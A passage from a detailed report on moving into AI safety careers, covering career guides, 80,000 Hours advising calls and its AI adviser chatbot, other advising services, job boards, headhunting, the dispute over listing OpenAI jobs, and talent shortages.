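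A safer way to judge whether a guide is current is to check the year of each important fact, which AI models the writer treats as current, and whether a few of the linked programmes still take applications. Nanda makes this easier by marking many recommendations "as of early Sept 2025" and warning that his advice on AI tools will date quickly.

### Whether guides change careers

None of these guides includes a count of readers who followed it and found work. The closest figure is the BlueDot facilitator's unsourced estimate that people have around a 30% chance of getting a job after the course, and some of those who get jobs would have found them anyway. The data scientist reports that BlueDot has trained more than 4,000 people and that some now work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI institute, but doesn't say what share do.

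Individual accounts show that guides influence what people study. The data scientist used the guides by 80,000 Hours, Nanda and Rogers-Smith. The graduate who kept following links thanked Nanda for persuading them to act instead. Neither had found a job in the field when they wrote their accounts.

Chapman (2025) gives the most detailed account of how much work a career change can take. Jim Chapman was a 57-year-old urban planning consultant with 30 years of leadership experience when he decided to work on existential risk. Between late 2023 and December 2024 he spent about 740 hours trying to make the change, more than twice as long as the study plan above. Roughly 200 of those hours went to courses and coaching, 130 to attending conferences and holding about 140 one-to-one conversations, and 165 to podcasts, videos and papers. He spent about 80 hours applying for 21 jobs, or nearly four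 hours on each, and the rest on paid contracts and trying to help start an organisation.

All 21 employers turned him down, and in March 2025 he was still looking. Nineteen of the applications were for senior operations posts, so his account isn't a test of the technical guides. He had help from four career services, a supportive family and a job he could keep, so people with less time or money might have had to stop much sooner.

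Chapman concluded that independent study was essential but wouldn't get him a job offer, and that he should look for quick, inexpensive tests that put him in touch with people. His contracts support this. The Centre for Effective Altruism asked him to help with its first operations budget after he had met its chief executive and applied for a job there, and a researcher he met on a programme for new founders paid him to help with a government filing.

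He had assumed that little of his past experience would carry over, so he didn't see until about April 2024 that his existing skills might be useful. 80,000 Hours now tells people with operations experience that the field really needs them. But one operations job he applied for drew 170 applicants, and he was one of about 20 who reached the work test.

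## One-to-one advising calls

People who want more than a written guide can apply for a call with an adviser. 80,000 Hours has described its calls, from the application form to the follow-up, in more detail than the other advisers have.

### Getting a call

The application takes about ten minutes. 80,000 Hours' head of advising said in a reply on *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising* that it has only two substantive questions, about which problems the applicant thinks are most pressing and which careers they are considering. A couple of paragraphs are enough, and applicants don't need a finished plan. 80,000 Hours usually replies within two weeks.

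According to *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, 80,000 Hours looks for people who make social impact one of their main career goals, think about it analytically, know the basic ideas in its career guide, are interested in its top problems (especially AI), and could excel in a challenging career. It is much more likely to accept people who have already used its material. As a rule of thumb, it suggests applying after reading the guide, listening to an introductory podcast series, reading a book such as Toby Ord's *The Precipice* or taking an online course.

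80,000 Hours uses software to help select applicants. It developed the software's criteria from over 20,000 applications that staff had reviewed by hand and over 6,000 calls. When it is highly confident that the software matches staff judgement, it may act on the result without anyone reading the application. In many other cases, a staff member also reviews the application. Staff check samples from time to time, and applicants can ask by email for another review. 80,000 Hours describes its testing as rigorous but gives no error rate. Matching staff judgement is also a limited test, because software that copies past decisions will copy past mistakes, and nobody finds out what rejected applicants would have done with a call.

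Applications have grown much faster than calls. The table gives figures from 80,000 Hours' 2025 review and the ratio calculated from them.

| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications | Average usefulness rating, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 | 5.91 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 | 5.98 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 | 5.88 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 | 5.91 |
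| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 | 6.03 |

The ratio only approximates an acceptance rate. Accepted applicants who never book a call and people who apply twice lower it, while second calls raise it. Some calls also take place the year after the application. 80,000 Hours said in *Our advisors want to talk with more people than ever before* (2022) that it was speaking with about 50% of applicants, well above the ratio for either 2021 or 2022, so the true acceptance rate may have been higher than the table suggests. Delays can't explain the fall in the ratio. Even if every call in 2024 had come from an application made in 2023, there would have been only 17 calls per 100 applications.

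The usefulness rating barely moved while the ratio fell by more than half. Either advisers were already choosing people whom a call would help, or the scale leaves little room to improve on a score near 6. 80,000 Hours doesn't say what share of advisees gave a rating. People may also rate a call highly and then do exactly what they had already planned.

### The higher bar and the search for particular people

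80,000 Hours raised its bar for accepting applicants in 2025, which cut the number of calls by about 20%. It says staffing is the main limit on growth and one reason for being more selective. In the same review, it expected to keep holding around 1,400 calls a year, more than in 2024. These figures are consistent if the 20% cut is relative to the number of calls it would otherwise have held.

The bar for getting a call rose most for people whose main interest isn't AI. The head of advising told student organisers that the team would still talk to people considering any of its top problems, including animal welfare, and had useful advice about them. A sceptical reader replied that organisers should recommend the calls only to students who lean towards AI, or who are undecided and might suit it, and should warn them that they will hear only about AI careers. The warning is exaggerated, but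 the advice about whom to send is sensible, because a student interested in animal welfare now risks a rejection that a student interested in AI might avoid.

The organisation has also started offering calls to talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon but haven't applied. This saves time if they are better suited than the average applicant. Before it closed, Arkose relied on the same method, and 179 of its calls came from emails to researchers. Arkose thought a clumsy approach could make a senior researcher less interested in AI safety, and guessed that this risk had put funders off.

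80,000 Hours now wants to hold more calls. Asked why the organisation had only 50 staff after 15 years, Koehler said it was probably a mistake not to have grown sooner, and blamed excessive caution in hiring and several changes of chief executive. In May 2026 it advertised for up to three more advisers, each to hold 10 to 12 calls a week. At that pace, three people working 45 weeks a year would hold about 1,500 calls, more than the whole team held in 2024. They may hold fewer in practice, since the four advisers it had in early 2026 aimed for roughly 300 calls in three months, or about six a week each.

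### Before and during the call

80,000 Hours lets people it accepts for advising choose an adviser, and sends them a preparation document that asks how they define positive impact, which problems they want to work on and which careers appeal to them. Abigail Hoskin, then an adviser there, suggested on the Effective Altruism Forum setting aside an hour for the document, and considered it one of the most valuable parts of advising. Anyone can copy the document and fill it in without applying, so some of the benefit that people credit to the call may come from writing they could have done alone.

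One reader put off applying for months, wanting to "save" the call until they felt ready, then applied the night a friend mentioned the preparation document. Hoskin advises against waiting, because a plan is easier to correct early.

For someone early in their career, a call usually follows this order:

1. The adviser asks about their present situation and what they will do by default if nothing changes.
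2. They set skills aside and discuss what the world needs, how to choose between problems, and what the person values.
3. They return to skills and interests, and ask which of those problems the person could help to solve.
4. They compare long-term paths, including cheap ways to test the person's fit, and then any decision that is close.
5. They list what is still uncertain and how to find out more.
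6. They agree on actions for the next week, month, six months and year, and on when to take them.

Advisers may also ask how soon the person needs a new job, what pay and locations they can accept, and which preference they would give up first for the right role. They ask different questions of people who have already settled on a problem, such as what their *theory of change* is, meaning the steps by which their work would lead to the result they want.

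Discussing problems before skills stops people from considering only jobs like their current one. This order is less helpful to someone with 20 years of experience, who may need to know quickly which of their skills an AI safety organisation would pay for. Calls last only about half an hour, so an experienced person should put that question in the preparation document.

80,000 Hours' advisers don't usually edit CVs, review cover letters or rehearse interviews. Hoskin said this is because many other services already do so, and because helping one candidate beat another does less for the world than helping someone choose better work. The second reason is weaker when a job is hard to fill or a strong candidate interviews badly, because the employer may then miss the better person.

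### Introductions and follow-up

80,000 Hours' advisers introduce some people to experts or hiring managers, but whether they can help may depend on who is looking for people at the time. Zac Kenton, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, says introductions through 80,000 Hours played a big part in his getting an internship at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. He is one of a handful of people the organisation chose to quote, so his experience doesn't show how often introductions help.

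People can also let the advisers recommend them for suitable roles. After the call they are invited to a Slack group for former advisees, where they can meet others and hear about vacancies. Advisers sometimes make small grants when a lack of money is preventing someone from making a career move. In *Open position*, its 2026 job notice for advisers, 80,000 Hours wanted someone to work out when such grants help and to assess those already made.

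The adviser sometimes stays in touch, but 80,000 Hours often speaks to people only once. It is most willing to hold a second call when something has changed, such as when someone has finished a course, switched to a different problem or narrowed the choice to a few options. A useful follow-up exercise is to write down five uncertainties that could change the decision, then two to four easy ways to reduce them. The pharmacist considering AI biosecurity might write "Would I enjoy policy work?" and arrange to talk to someone who does it.

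### How the other services differ

Probably Good built its present service with advice from 80,000 Hours, which it thanked for instrumental input both early on and at the relaunch in April 2025. In its announcements, Probably Good doesn't explain what was wrong with the programme it scrapped. It now wants to shorten the process so it can advise more people, and to offer them more kinds of support. When a reader asked which of the two organisations to go to, Probably Good recommended applying to both.

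Successif offers much more help with the job search. Its *Insights for people transitioning into AI Global Catastrophic Risk Mitigation* reports more than 400 sessions with over 200 people, an average of about two each. Successif's advisers comment on application materials, hold mock interviews, prepare people for conferences and check their progress, sometimes for months. They take family commitments and finances into account and run an online community for people making similar moves. They don't promise a job, apply on anyone's behalf or act as therapists.

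Successif also wants its clients to spend less time studying and more time meeting people. One client talked to about 100 people before finding a suitable role. Another volunteered for four organisations, none of which had advertised, and later joined an AI safety organisation's advisory board. Successif picked these examples from its successes, but its warning that study can become a comfortable way to avoid applying matches Chapman's conclusion after his 740 hours.

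AI Safety Quest's volunteers mostly help newcomers find their way around the field. One commented on *New homepage for AI safety resources* that they share AISafety.com more than any other site and could spend about a third of their calls giving a tour of it. Someone who already knows the site will therefore learn less from a call. Mentorship is among the most frequent requests, as Lons noted on the forum LessWrong, but a single 30-minute call can't provide it.

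| Service | What it offers | Contact after the first call | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Help choosing a problem and a path, introductions | Often none, but some continued contact or second calls | 1,317 calls in 2024 |
| Probably Good | Feedback on plans across many causes, referral to specialists | More support planned | Over 500 calls by May 2026 |
| Successif | Strategy, feedback on applications, mock interviews | Check-ins over weeks or months | Over 400 sessions with more than 200 people |
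| AI Safety Quest | Orientation, courses and communities | Office hours and team-forming sessions | One to four calls a week per volunteer |
| Arkose (closed) | Advice on research, funding and jobs in 30 to 45 minutes | Not applicable now | 311 people in about 18 months |

Smaller services suit particular people better. Consultants for Impact offers calls to consultants about their focus and contacts, Magnify Mentoring arranges a series of meetings with one mentor, and Safe AI Germany offers knowledge of the local job market. Impact Academy combines coaching with expert conversations and personalised introductions.

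Of the closed services, only Arkose has explained in any detail why it closed. After the major funders turned it down, it chose to close rather than redesign its work in the hope of pleasing them.

### AdvisorBot and the AI adviser

In late 2025, the trial version of 80,000 Hours' AdvisorBot helped people explore jobs, get career advice and prepare for calls. By July 2026 the organisation was telling newcomers to use the chatbot first and then apply to the human team (*Personalised career advice*). The organisation now calls the chatbot the AI adviser, and anyone can use it without applying.

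*AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)* (Addison, Luca and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI advising tool, which ran at the time on Anthropic's Claude Fable model. The team added a job board search, a career quiz, a memory of what the user has said, and email reminders about deadlines. Users can also choose to add their details to the database that 80,000 Hours' headhunters search.

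In July the organisation told users that the chatbot was "trained on our research", which could mislead them. Addison and colleagues explain that they did no extra training. The model can draw on 80,000 Hours' ideas because Anthropic's general training data included them, and it has instructions to search for the original material when details or recent changes matter. It is worth asking the chatbot for the source of any figure or deadline it gives.

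The chatbot is available immediately, has unlimited time and can search for niche vacancies that a human adviser may not know about. If someone asks for a job in animal welfare, it will help them find one, but if they ask which problem to choose, it will bring up AI safety. A human adviser can vouch for someone to a colleague and may know unpublished information about an organisation.

The team's main quality test uses invented cases of what it calls the "rationally pessimistic user", someone who rightly suspects that a job is beyond them for now. Developers check that the chatbot doesn't reply with empty encouragement. The test is sensible, because flattery could lead someone to waste months on hopeless applications. The team hasn't published how often the chatbot passes, or said whether it also tests if the chatbot discourages people who would have succeeded.

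Users gave the chatbot an average of 6.0 out of 7 in 911 responses, almost the same as the rating for human calls in 2024. The two figures aren't comparable, because the chatbot asks for a rating after its fourth message. People who left earlier are missing, and those who answer haven't yet tried the advice. JP Addison, who wrote the post, has seen the chatbot give poorly calibrated answers and recommends discussing its conclusions with a friend or mentor. Addison also concedes that an ordinary chatbot is hard to beat and suggests trying both. An applicant can do this in an evening by giving each one the same CV and job advert, then comparing how frankly each describes where the CV falls short.

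In November 2026 Rodriguez made the chatbot the first step in her appeal to switch to AI safety. The written version, *We need you — yes, you — to pivot to work on AI safety*, tells readers to describe their background to the chatbot, look at the roles and projects it finds, and let its reminders keep them on track. Her example is Anca Florescu, who had spent about 15 years running operations at an education company. One person's experience can't show how many users make the switch, but the reminders may help some who would otherwise drop out.

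### How calls go wrong

The most common disappointment is probably generic advice. The pharmacist has received it if her adviser would have sent a new graduate the same links, or if nothing on the call depended on her experience with medicines. Preparation documents and being able to choose an adviser reduce this risk. One user told Hoskin that the advisers she worked with seemed to have little professional experience, and she agreed that more life experience would help. By September 2026, the four advisers 80,000 Hours listed included a former equity analyst, a machine-learning engineer and a lawyer who had worked on biosecurity and politics. 80,000 Hours expects a new adviser to know two or three fields well enough within a year to challenge senior people in them. If the pharmacist still gets a list of ten links, she could ask which two to start with and why.

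An adviser can also persuade someone too easily. 80,000 Hours says in its job notice that its advisers often aim to change how someone thinks about a problem or how they might contribute, and many advisees admire the organisation before they apply. Hoskin encourages people to apply even if they disagree with the website, and Successif tells clients that its advisers won't tell them what to do, but outsiders have little means of checking whether calls live up to these good intentions. Managers at 80,000 Hours can't sit in on every call, so they rely on advisers to report the ones that went badly. An adviser who has talked someone into a poor plan may think the call went well, and the advisee may give it a high rating.

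The pharmacist should worry if she can't defend her new plan without quoting the adviser, or if the adviser never asked what would change her mind. Before she resigns from the hospital, she could explain the plan to a colleague who knows nothing about effective altruism and speak to a second adviser with different priorities.

Referrals fail when they lead to a course that has closed its applications, an expert who doesn't reply or another adviser who turns the person away. Someone could go from Probably Good to 80,000 Hours and be no further along a fortnight later. The directory *Advisors* helps by marking which services are active, and the chatbot's deadline reminders may prevent some wasted applications. On a call, the pharmacist can ask whether the expert has agreed to be introduced and when the course next takes applicants. If the adviser doesn't know, the pharmacist should check the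 referral before building a plan around it.

Rejection can leave people without help when they most need it. A teacher in higher education who had just been turned down for a call asked under Hoskin's post whether they were "a lost cause" or seemed not to need advice. Hoskin had already warned people to read little into a rejection, since some very promising applicants are too early in their careers, but the teacher couldn't tell from this which explanation applied. 80,000 Hours often suggests another adviser or sends resources such as a free book, and it welcomes new applications, particularly when someone's situation has changed. Rejected applicants can now also use the chatbot the same day.

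The service had also rejected its head of advising when they were a student organiser, and they remembered other rejections that slowed a job search. Successif prepares its clients for rejection. One client set monthly targets of five declined applications and five unanswered messages, so that each refusal counted as progress, and the organisation suggests celebrating every tenth rejection with a dinner. 80,000 Hours' calls are a poorer fit for someone who keeps reaching interviews and failing them, because that person needs mock interviews and honest feedback on their answers before applying again.

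## Job boards and headhunting

A job board can help far more people than advisers have time to talk to. In 2024, 80,000 Hours published 5,498 vacancies and recorded 961,519 clicks on them, while its advisers held 1,317 calls. Headhunters start with a particular post at an employer and look for people to fill it.

### How 80,000 Hours chooses and ranks vacancies

80,000 Hours lists a vacancy if it thinks the job could help solve one of its priority problems or build career capital for doing so later. Staff regularly check the vacancy pages of organisations they know, and hear of other jobs from experts, colleagues and the public. They normally spend less than a minute reviewing a vacancy when they know the employer and the type of role. They take longer over unfamiliar ones and sometimes ask an outside expert.

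Staff would have needed about 92 hours, a little over two working weeks, to spend one minute on each vacancy published in 2024, and they also had to look at jobs they turned down. 80,000 Hours correctly calls the jobs "handpicked" on the board's front page, but a minute isn't long enough to find out whether a team is well run. It tells users to treat a listing as a good sign but not to read anything into a job's absence. It thinks it probably misses jobs at new organisations, at large ones with too many vacancies to sort through, and outside the United States and Britain.

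Users can sort vacancies by publication date, by deadline, or by a score that combines age with a rating from staff:

score = 1,000 × (rating + 1) ÷ (age in working days)^1.8

80,000 Hours adapted the formula from the technology news site Hacker News. A second version, called "Ranked", replaces the exponent 1.8 with 1.1, so older jobs move down the list more slowly. For example, if staff rated one job 9 ten working days ago and another job 1 three working days ago, the first formula puts the newer job ahead by 277 points to 158, while the second puts the higher-rated job ahead by 794 to 597. "Ranked" therefore suits someone who checks the board only once a month. 80,000 Hours tested other ranking methods in late 2025 and found that its existing one performed best.

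Some users don't realise that the board includes jobs whose main benefit is career capital. A critic ran a Twitter poll on this before September 2023, and 55% of 140 voters said they hadn't known and thought it mattered. The critic considered the problem mostly fixed after 80,000 Hours changed the site, but called the board misleading again in August 2026. Conor Barnes, who manages the board, denies that this is hidden, and points out in a forum comment that such jobs carry a "Career development" tag and users can filter them out. The filter doesn't remove entry-level and junior jobs that work directly on a problem, although 80,000 Hours sees career capital as a primary benefit of those jobs too.

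### Clicks, jobs found and employers' opinions

The board's traffic has grown much faster than its listings. The last column of the table divides clicks by vacancies.

| Year | Vacancies published | Clicks | Clicks per vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,820 | 146,532 | 81 |
| 2021 | 3,212 | 221,906 | 69 |
| 2022 | 4,317 | 431,602 | 100 |
| 2023 | 5,210 | 781,381 | 150 |
| 2024 | 5,498 | 961,519 | 175 |

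Over the two years to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours doubled clicks on its job board while more than halving the staff time needed to run it, partly through automation. The benefit to users is harder to measure. It knew of 142 people who found a job, volunteer project or grant through the board in 2024. Even if the true figure were three times as high, which 80,000 Hours thinks possible, there would have been about 2,300 clicks for each person who found one. One person may click on dozens of jobs, so this ratio is not a success rate.

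80,000 Hours later surveyed 91 organisations that might have hired through the board, and learned of about 181 more placements. These may span more than one year, so they don't show that the board did better than in 2024. Among the 45 employers that gave usable answers, applicants from the board made up about 20.8% of top candidates. That is a large share for a single free website, though the figure covers only about half of the employers surveyed, and a top candidate may not get the job.

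The employers also reported more weak applicants than in 2024. Their median satisfaction stayed at 8 out of 10, so most seem to think the good candidates are worth the extra sorting. The growth also hurts applicants, since each competes with more people.

The board's experience labels may be misleading. Barnes counted 287 biosecurity vacancies in 2025, and half had an entry-level or junior tag. A job seeker replied that many "junior" posts also accept senior candidates or require a postgraduate degree, so a recent graduate may be competitive for far fewer than half.

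### Other boards, and the jobs 80,000 Hours dropped

Probably Good's job board was getting more than 150,000 clicks a year by May 2026, 38 times as many as in its previous evaluation period but about a sixth of the number 80,000 Hours recorded for its board in 2024. The organization widened the board's coverage, then launched a new version that lets users filter for the jobs whose impact Probably Good is more confident about. It hasn't said how many of the 85 or more career changes it reports came through the board, so nobody can compare the two boards on jobs found.

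In 2026 a forum commenter complained that 80,000 Hours had stopped listing mid-level and senior roles outside AI. 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) confirms part of this. In July the organisation stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It still lists entry-level and junior jobs in those areas, and has slightly widened its criteria for them. The change does not affect jobs at any level in biosecurity, nuclear security, building effective altruism or *macrostrategy* (research on humanity's large-scale priorities).

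Barnes made the decision because recent AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thinks experienced people would do much more good in work related to transformative AI, which he considers quite plausible within five years. He kept the junior jobs mainly because they teach skills people could later use in work on AI. Keeping them makes most sense if transformative AI is further off, because five years would give junior charity workers little time to use those skills on AI.

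His answer to people who would be better suited to other causes is that every area needs operations, strategy and communications staff. This is reasonable for an accountant but much less so for the specialists the change affects most, such as an epidemiologist who has spent 15 years on malaria.

He also reports that about 88% of users since early 2025 had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI, and 8% only or mostly on other jobs. This suggests that few current users will miss the dropped jobs. But 80,000 Hours had been making AI jobs more prominent during that period, and the figures exclude people who had already stopped visiting.

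80,000 Hours now links more prominently to Probably Good, Animal Advocacy Careers and the EA Opportunity Board, which focuses on effective altruism organisations. In a July 2026 comment on *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles*, Barnes recommended his own board to people who expect transformative AI in the coming years, and the others to people who are unsure about that and want more variety.

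### How headhunting works

Barnes, in *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*, guesses that more than 80% of senior hires in effective altruism happen without a public advert, compared with around 20% of junior ones. If his impression is right, a senior person might get more from being in a headhunter's database than from reading job boards, which can't list unadvertised vacancies.

A search by 80,000 Hours now goes roughly like this:

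1. A hiring manager tells the headhunting team about the role and the person they want.
2. An AI system searches the team's database and produces a first list.
3. A headhunter checks the list, removes poor matches and looks for better ones.
4. The hiring manager receives the names and decides whom to contact.
5. The team later finds out whom the manager contacted and whether anyone got the job.

Unlike many commercial headhunters, the team usually leaves employers to persuade candidates to apply and to assess them, so even a good list of candidates is no use if the employer doesn't follow up.

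80,000 Hours paused headhunting in January 2021, partly because early data favoured advising and partly because it thought it was running too many programmes for a team of about 15. By the time it restarted headhunting in 2023, there were more jobs to fill, transformative AI seemed closer, and the organisation knew about many more people's careers. These are good reasons to try again, though none shows that headhunting had become better value than advising.

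By mid-2025 the restarted service had run 491 searches and knew of 24 placements in which the search made some difference, a rate of 4.9%. The eventual rate is probably higher, because only 227 of the searches took place in 2023 and 2024, and many employers in the later searches may not have finished hiring. If all 24 placements came from the first 227 searches, the rate for those searches would be 10.6%.

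The team also sent longer lists as it grew, averaging 14 names per search in 2023 and 31 in 2024. Over those two years it sent 5,376 names, or 224 for each of the 24 placements it knew of by mid-2025. Hiring managers turn down most of the people listed, which takes little time if they can do it at a glance but a lot if they interview them first.

Probably Good ran a much smaller trial, making more than 240 referrals for 11 roles before it paused the service. It still thinks a more ambitious version would probably be worthwhile.

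### Automating the search

80,000 Hours staff used to spend two to five hours on each search. At one placement for every 20 searches, that comes to 40 to 100 hours per placement. In late April 2025, the organization launched an automated service that needs as little as five minutes of staff time per search. The hiring manager fills in a form, a language model writes a list of candidates, and a person checks it and sends it within one or two working days. The team completed 100 searches in the second quarter of 2025. Its previous record was 47.

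If the automated lists were as good as the old ones, 20 searches would take less than two hours. 80,000 Hours called their quality a big uncertainty and still sifted some lists by hand. It began tracking hiring managers' satisfaction and the number of "strong new leads", meaning people a manager contacted after first hearing of them from the list. Its update for late 2025 counted 647 of these. Contacting someone shows interest but falls well short of hiring them.

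In the same period the team shifted its effort from full automation to searches that people carry out with AI tools. It had come to think that a few excellent searches for the most important organisations were worth more than many good ones, and that doing them would teach it how to improve the automated tool. Faster searches would also have helped little, because by mid-2025 the team could comfortably produce 10 to 20 lists a week and was short of worthwhile jobs to search for. Finding one person whom an AI safety institute had overlooked could help a great deal.

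Demand then rose. De Santis reports that in one quarter of 2026 the team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations, and that hiring managers contacted about three times as many of its candidates as in a typical quarter. She also reports that the service has helped place more than 40 people since 2025. This count probably uses a looser definition than the earlier count of 24, which included only cases where the search changed something.

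The service's biggest weakness is still its database. About half of the people employers hired weren't in it, so a better search couldn't have found them. Even those who were in it may have applied without the service's help. 80,000 Hours responded by advertising for someone to run the database, build partnerships with fellowships and other organisations, and set rules for using people's data responsibly.

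### Jobs at companies that build frontier AI

The 80,000 Hours job board lists some jobs at companies that develop the most advanced AI systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics think these companies are creating the danger that AI safety work is supposed to reduce. A forum user called Remmelt emailed staff about this in May 2023 and published his criticism in February 2024 in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*. He objected that some listings looked like lobbying or engineering support rather than safety work, and that the board didn't warn applicants about the companies' conduct. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied at the time that a job at such a company could be the best step for some readers, even if the job wasn't in safety.

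80,000 Hours became stricter about listing OpenAI jobs in 2024, after several safety researchers left the company, some saying they no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. News also came out that OpenAI had threatened to take back shares that departing staff had already earned unless they agreed not to criticise it. From about June, 80,000 Hours listed only information security and direct safety jobs at the company.

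This didn't satisfy Raemon, another forum user, who published *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* in July 2024. Raemon accepted that a few people might do good inside OpenAI, but thought they would need a clear plan and a strong will to resist pressure from colleagues. A public job board sends people there without checking for either. Raemon also argued that OpenAI had broken several commitments, including its promise of computing power for its safety team, and thought it should have to prove itself before safety advocates helped it recruit for free.

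One reply was that OpenAI would fill the jobs anyway, so it was better for safety-minded people to have them. This resembles the replaceability argument that 80,000 Hours once made about banking. Raemon answered that the departures suggested such people couldn't achieve much there. Another commenter, Elizabeth, doubted that anyone qualified for an OpenAI safety job would learn of it only from 80,000 Hours, since they would surely know of the company already. She made an exception for security specialists, who might never have thought of applying.

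Elizabeth's question weakens the case for listing safety research jobs. If the best candidates don't need the listing, its main effect may be to make the company look approved. One commenter saw little harm in listing these jobs, but suggested that if many users were new and ignored disclaimers, the board could hide jobs that need careful thought behind an extra click.

Barnes kept the listings. He agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise work on existential safety, but he saw the board as a list of useful jobs, not an endorsement of employers. Over the following weeks he rewrote the company's description. He changed "leading" to "frontier", which Raemon had suggested because it sounded less like praise, and added a link to concerns about the company. Nanda, who works for the rival Google DeepMind, welcomed the change but thought the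 link should lead to the threats over pay, since he would warn a friend about them. On LessWrong's copy of the thread, a commenter had called it irresponsible to refer people to OpenAI without any such warning.

In mid-2026, 80,000 Hours' policy was to endorse the role and not the organisation. Barnes adds that the board doesn't list *capabilities* jobs, which make AI systems more powerful, at frontier companies. It also doesn't list jobs that seem harmful in the hope that its users would do less harm in them than someone else would, or jobs that a person would have to do badly in order to do good. This is much stricter than the 2012 position on replaceability. 80,000 Hours also advises people to work for an employer that seems harmful only if the role is significantly better than their other options, because the job could change their values or lend support to the harm.

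Geoffrey Miller, who had also criticised the organisation's 2025 strategy, rejects the distinction between safety and capabilities work. He thinks nobody can reliably control superintelligence, so safety teams only make dangerous companies look responsible. Someone who agrees with him should want every safety job at these companies removed from the board. For anyone less certain, the harder question is whether staff can tell from outside which safety jobs are real. Barnes says staff have rejected some OpenAI jobs they weren't confident in, and invites users to report others.

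In practice, endorsing a role isn't always separate from endorsing the employer. Barnes once removed all of Manifund's listings after reading news about the funding platform. He didn't announce the decision, so users couldn't tell from the board that he objected to the organisation. Someone applying for a safety job at an AI company therefore shouldn't rely on the listing alone. They can ask former members of the team whether the company gave them the computing power and independence it promised.

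## Talent shortages and hundreds of applicants per job

80,000 Hours has described AI safety as short of people rather than money for most of the past decade, and in November 2026 Rodriguez repeated that safety organisations couldn't find enough of the right people. Yet jobs in the field often attract hundreds of applicants each. Both can be true, since an institute may receive 500 applications and still not find the head of operations it needs. But an applicant who hears only about the shortage will badly overestimate her chances.

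### Where the talent gap came from

Todd argued in 2015 that readers should pay more attention to talent gaps than to funding gaps. Some problems already had willing donors but too few people with the right skills, so someone planning to earn to give might do more good by working directly on one of them. AI safety fitted this argument well, as Wiblin's 2017 profile showed.

80,000 Hours then tried to measure the gap by surveying leaders of effective altruism organisations in 2017 and 2018. It asked roughly how much money they would need to receive to make up for losing a typical recent hire's work for three years. They often answered hundreds of thousands of dollars for a junior hire and millions for a senior one. A reader could easily conclude that one more employee was worth more than an ordinary graduate could ever donate.

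That conclusion doesn't follow, because the question was about people the organisations had already found, vetted and trained. If an institute wouldn't give up its new researcher for $1 million, part of that sum reflects the trouble of searching again and the months before a replacement becomes useful. If the runner-up had been nearly as good, the researcher added much less than $1 million by taking the job. The figure also doesn't show whether a typical reader could do the work.

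80,000 Hours later accepted that it should have been more sceptical of these figures and that nobody should rely heavily on them. It had thought too little about cases where hiring and managing a recruit takes up a lot of senior staff time, which cancels out much of the benefit. It still believed its core advice was right.

In late 2018 it also published a clarification of the phrase "talent gap", which many readers had taken to mean that any talented person was in short supply. It proposed naming the missing skill instead. Any bright graduate could read "AI safety needs talent" as an invitation, but most would see from "institutes need people who can supervise machine-learning researchers" that they don't yet have the skill in short supply.

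Many readers had also focused on jobs at effective altruism organisations, which had few vacancies. 80,000 Hours concluded that one post on the subject hadn't been enough. It expanded its job board, and almost all the jobs it added were at other organisations.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* still says the field will need more people "across the board", from researchers to podcasters. It argues that talent is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the best performers achieve far more than their colleagues. This is a good reason to widen the search for exceptional people, but it also gives employers a reason to reject nearly everyone they find, so it can't reassure a typical applicant.

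### The 2019 account of a year's applications

*After one year of applying for EA jobs*, published under a pseudonym in 2019, describes applying for 20 positions in 12 months and receiving no offers. It lists the hours spent on each application. Most of the jobs concerned the long-term future, building the effective altruism movement, or supporting work such as grant-making, so the results don't reflect the AI safety job market alone. The account spread so widely that the author took down a CV that showed their name.

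The author summed up the year with a bitter joke in which employers say they only ever wanted "capable people. Not you." The author thought that if they had known how competitive the jobs were, they might have picked applications more carefully and explored other careers sooner, or applied for the same jobs without feeling like a failure after each rejection.

One person's year can't show whether the employers chose well. Another applicant for similar jobs received about 23 rejections before getting two offers, so the author may have been employable but unlucky. Still, the account showed how much people wanted these jobs. The author explained in the discussion that a post at a major effective altruism organisation felt like success, while the alternatives felt like years of hard work before they could contribute. Such a post also proved to others in the movement that a person was committed,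 which made it attractive for reasons other than its impact.

### Applicants and employers in 2026

Uladzislau Linnik and a co-author interviewed people on both sides of the AI safety job market in 2026. Linnik had spent more than ten years in business operations before trying to move into the field. The two first interviewed a small number of people who run or hire for AI safety organisations. Their second article draws on 25 new interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders and recruiters. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years, in areas such as law, government, health care and technology.

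The employers described receiving hundreds of applications for single posts, including 670 for one special projects role. Posts still stayed open for months. Seven of the professionals thought employers were too cautious, and some had encountered employers who said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person.

One applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial, which was more than the applicant would expect for a more senior job in another industry. Another applicant spent weeks on applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know what they had submitted.

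Employers often looked for signals that outsiders didn't recognise. Five people on the hiring side described questions that tested familiarity with the community, such as which events someone had attended, which programmes they had completed and whether they knew the vocabulary. People gain this familiarity by spending time in the community, but they can be excellent accountants without it. Three organisations had trouble judging credentials from elsewhere, and nine applicants didn't know which signals mattered. People told one product specialist to build something to prove their initiative, but nobody could say what sort of project would count.

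The first round of interviews suggests that employers don't agree on the signals either. Some put commitment to the mission first and expected to teach the rest, while others put professional skill first, reasoning that anyone willing to accept the pay must care about the problem. Linnik and his co-author thought employers might also mistake a lack of background knowledge for a lack of commitment. Such knowledge can be learned quickly. One senior professional who knew nothing about AI safety learned enough within weeks and made their organisation much more efficient.

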